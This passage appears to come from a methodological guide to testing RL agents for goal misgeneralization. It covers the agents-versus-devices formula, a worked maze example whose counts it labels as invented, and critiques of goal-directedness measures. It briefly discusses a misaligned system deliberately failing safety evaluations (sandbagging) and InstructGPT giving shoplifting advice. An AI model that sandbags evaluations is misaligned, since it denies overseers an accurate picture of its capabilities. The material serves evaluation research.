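An agent that reaches neither goal may be lost, or it may be heading for something the tester never thought of. Langosco and colleagues use a method by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) that does not need a short list of candidates. It compares two families of explanation for an observed path τ. In the first, the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal R. In the second, it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that turns the current observation into a move. Each family gets a probability for the path, averaged over all its members with prior weights η:

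p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths.

The test used a 20×20 grid world in which every accessible cell was an equally weighted possible goal. An agent takes the best move toward its goal, except for a share ε of moves that are random, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device makes random moves in the same way but observes only the type of cell ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal). The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

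| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classifies the second row, which imitates goal misgeneralization, and the third, which imitates a capability failure. In the second row, it favors the agent explanation by a factor of e^15.9, or about 8 million. In the third, it favors the device explanation by only about 14 to 1. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, so the device family explains the path in the third row about as well as pure chance does.

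A script generated the paths, so the experiment shows that the formula separates clean examples. Paths from trained networks will be messier. A mouse that walks a dozen cells in a straight line across open ground could get the device label whatever its goal, because one deterministic device in four contains the rule "go right when the cell ahead is empty", while only a few of the several hundred goals single out that path. Using levels in which the route has to turn helps.

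The agent label also doesn't identify the goal. The second and fourth rows both get 0.9999, and the reward distinguishes them. Testers can use the same formula to find the likely goal by ranking the candidates by p(τ | R) · η(R). Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For most testers, the method is practical in small grids and elsewhere is useful as a clear definition of "acts capably."

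### A verdict worked through

Suppose a mouse finds its way by images of a maze, and the cheese was always in the top-left corner during training. A tester generates 1,000 layouts and makes two levels from each. The control level keeps the cheese in the corner and has a sham edit elsewhere. The test level has the cheese in another cell at the same path length. A planner can reach both places in every level. These counts are invented:

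| | Control levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent reaches the cheese first | 940 | 70 |
| Tested agent reaches the corner first | same cell | 840 |
| Tested agent reaches neither | 60 | 90 |
| Tested agent enters the cheese's cell first, cheese invisible | not run | 50 |
| Explorer enters the cheese's cell | 380 | 390 |
| Explorer enters the corner | 380 | 370 |
| Reference agent reaches the cheese | 950 | 930 |

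The mouse succeeds in 94% of control levels, so it can still navigate after the sham edit. The explorer enters the cheese's cell 1 percentage point more often in the test levels than in the control levels, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 90% interval from −2.6 to 4.6. The interval for the corner runs from −4.6 to 2.6. Both intervals lie within 5 points of zero, so the edit did not change the difficulty of reaching either place by more than that margin.

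The reference agent reaches the cheese in 93% of test levels, so a network of this kind can detect the moved cheese and get to it. The tested agent goes to the corner in 84% of levels and to the cheese in 7%. When the cheese is invisible, it still enters the cell containing the cheese in 5% of levels, so most of its visits to the cheese are accidental.

The tested agent's success fell by 87 points and the reference agent's by 2, a difference of 85 points with a standard error of 1.5. The tested agent reached the proxy goal but not the intended one, and the control results did not change, so this is goal misgeneralization.

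If the reference agent reached the cheese in 100 test levels instead of 930, and the tested agent's results stayed the same, the reference agent's success would fall by 85 points. The tested agent's drop would be only 2 points larger, with a standard error of 1.6. An agent trained to go for the cheese would then do about as badly as the tested agent.

The explorer's results show that the route has not become harder, but they don't measure visibility, which is the obvious other explanation. Suppose the tester renders the levels and finds that the moved cheese blends into the floor texture. The verdict is then a side effect of the edit. The mouse may still prefer the corner to the cheese, but the test no longer shows this, because a mouse that wants cheese and cannot see any might well go to where the cheese has always been. The remedy is to redraw the cheese and run the test again. If the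 rendering showed no problem, the tester would have to check the reference agent, which may have trained badly.

### Goals that are out of reach

The procedure starts by discarding unsolvable levels because they make any behavior look purposeful. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this objection to a measure by MacDermott and colleagues in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The measure rates a behavior as directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming the agent is optimizing for that goal predicts the behavior well. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. No strategy gets any cheese, so all strategies are equally good, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In a second example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so again every path is optimal.

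MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, so its score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior can get in that case, so all behaviors tie.

In the cheese mazes, the counterparts of these two examples are cheese sealed off by walls and cheese in the only corridor open to the mouse. A planner can detect the first kind of level, and a goal-agnostic baseline reveals the second because it reaches the cheese almost every time. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves call such problems technical and easy to address.

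A planner may also be able to reach a goal that the agent under test cannot. Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this by conditioning on capability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as first estimating the agent's capabilities in controlled environments, then computing the best behavior possible with those capabilities. The agent's behavior on the full task shows how willing it is to use them. According to Arghal and colleagues, the study found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance and generalizes across tasks.

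In a made-up example, two agents must fetch a key and then open a door. Agent A fetches the key in 80% of attempts when that is the whole task, and opens the door in 90% when it starts with the key. If the stages are independent, it should complete both in 72% of attempts, but it does so in only 36%. Agent B succeeds at the stages in 50% and 70% of attempts, so it should complete both in 35%, and it does so in 34%. The agents have almost the same score on the full task, but only A falls far short of its predicted score, and its goal might explain that gap.

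The weak point is that the capability tests also depend on how the agent chooses to behave. An agent that doesn't try in the separate stages will look incapable, and its poor result on the full task will then look like its best effort. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned goals could deliberately fail a safety-relevant evaluation when that is useful to it. This is a concern with capable language models, though hardly with a mouse in a grid.

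### Checking moves against the agent's own map

An agent can also make a wrong move because it misjudges where things are. If a network represents the goal as three cells too far to the left and walks there, the move is a perception error and provides little evidence about the network's preferences.

Arghal and colleagues decoded information from GPT-OSS-20B's activations and found the model's actions broadly consistent with it. A tester can apply this to a single wrong move by running a planner on the decoded map and checking whether the move would be correct if that map were accurate. If most of the wrong moves would be, the agent is probably pursuing the goal with a faulty map.

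The share of wrong moves that agree with the decoded map needs a baseline, because in an open grid a wrong move will agree with a random map about half the time. The baseline should be the same calculation with the map decoded from a different level of the same size. The probe can also be inaccurate, especially since the decoded maps are coarse, and an error of one cell can change which move counts as best.

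The same check can also provide evidence of misgeneralization. If a probe correctly locates the cheese and the mouse still walks to the corner, poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, though the network may not use the information the probe finds.

### What perfect matching cannot rule out

A mouse that wants cheese might fail to recognize it in an unfamiliar place and go to the corner instead. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. It counts for Langosco and colleagues, who introduce the concept with an agent that competently navigates to the wrong position and might not recognize the coin after it has been moved. Shah and colleagues use a definition under which it counts only if a little tuning would teach the mouse to go for the cheese.

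Experiments with more varied training give some idea of how much novelty matters. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the top-right corner, and varied its size from 1 to 16. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so having seen cheese in only one cell cannot fully explain why they do this. CoinRun agents needed less variety. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to go after coins anywhere.

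A mouse that follows a fixed rule, such as keeping to the left-hand wall, has no goal in the usual sense. The 2022 mazes are generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves a single route between any two cells, so a wall-follower with enough steps passes through every cell, including the corner and the one with the cheese. The published agents-and-devices test would not identify it as a device, because a wall-follower has to keep track of which way it is facing and the devices in that experiment do not.

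Transposing the maze can expose such a rule. A corner-seeking mouse should take the mirror image of its earlier route, while a left-hand wall-follower still keeps to the left and so explores the branches in a different order. Another check is to move the cheese within one layout. If the mouse always takes the same path until it reaches the cheese, it is not using the cheese's position.

Even eight training seeds may be too few for a claim about a training procedure. If eight agents with different seeds all misgeneralize, up to 31% of seeds could still behave differently, because at that rate all eight would misgeneralize about 5% of the time (0.69 to the eighth power). Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 agents that all misgeneralize. In their monster grid world, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length and discarded the best and the worst. That gives a stable picture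 of a typical agent, but it removes the unusual agents a tester might be looking for.

**Unlisted goals.** Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and no behavior in one maze distinguishes these. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This limits a goal test to comparing the goals the tester named, in the levels the tester built. Testing a new candidate goal requires new levels that separate it from the old ones. The result is still useful because it predicts what the agent will do when the named goals conflict.

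**Faulty rewards.** The table assumes that training rewarded the intended goal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. The model may have learned "be informative" as a proxy goal. But OpenAI told the people rating its answers for training to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the model learned what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

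### What to report

- **Goals and edit:** the candidate goals, what the edit changed, and what the sham edit changed.
- **Levels:** how many the generator made, how many the tester removed, and by which rule.
- **Difficulty and visibility:** path length, layout or planner measures and detector accuracy, for every candidate goal, in control and test levels.
- **Baselines:** the results of the goal-agnostic and reference agents on both sets, with the equivalence margin and confidence intervals.
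- **Outcomes:** counts of intended goal first, proxy goal first and neither, with the rate of accidental contact.
- **Seeds:** how many agents the tester trained, how many appear in the results, and how much they differ.
- **Verdict:** the pattern in the table that the results match, and the control result that would change it.
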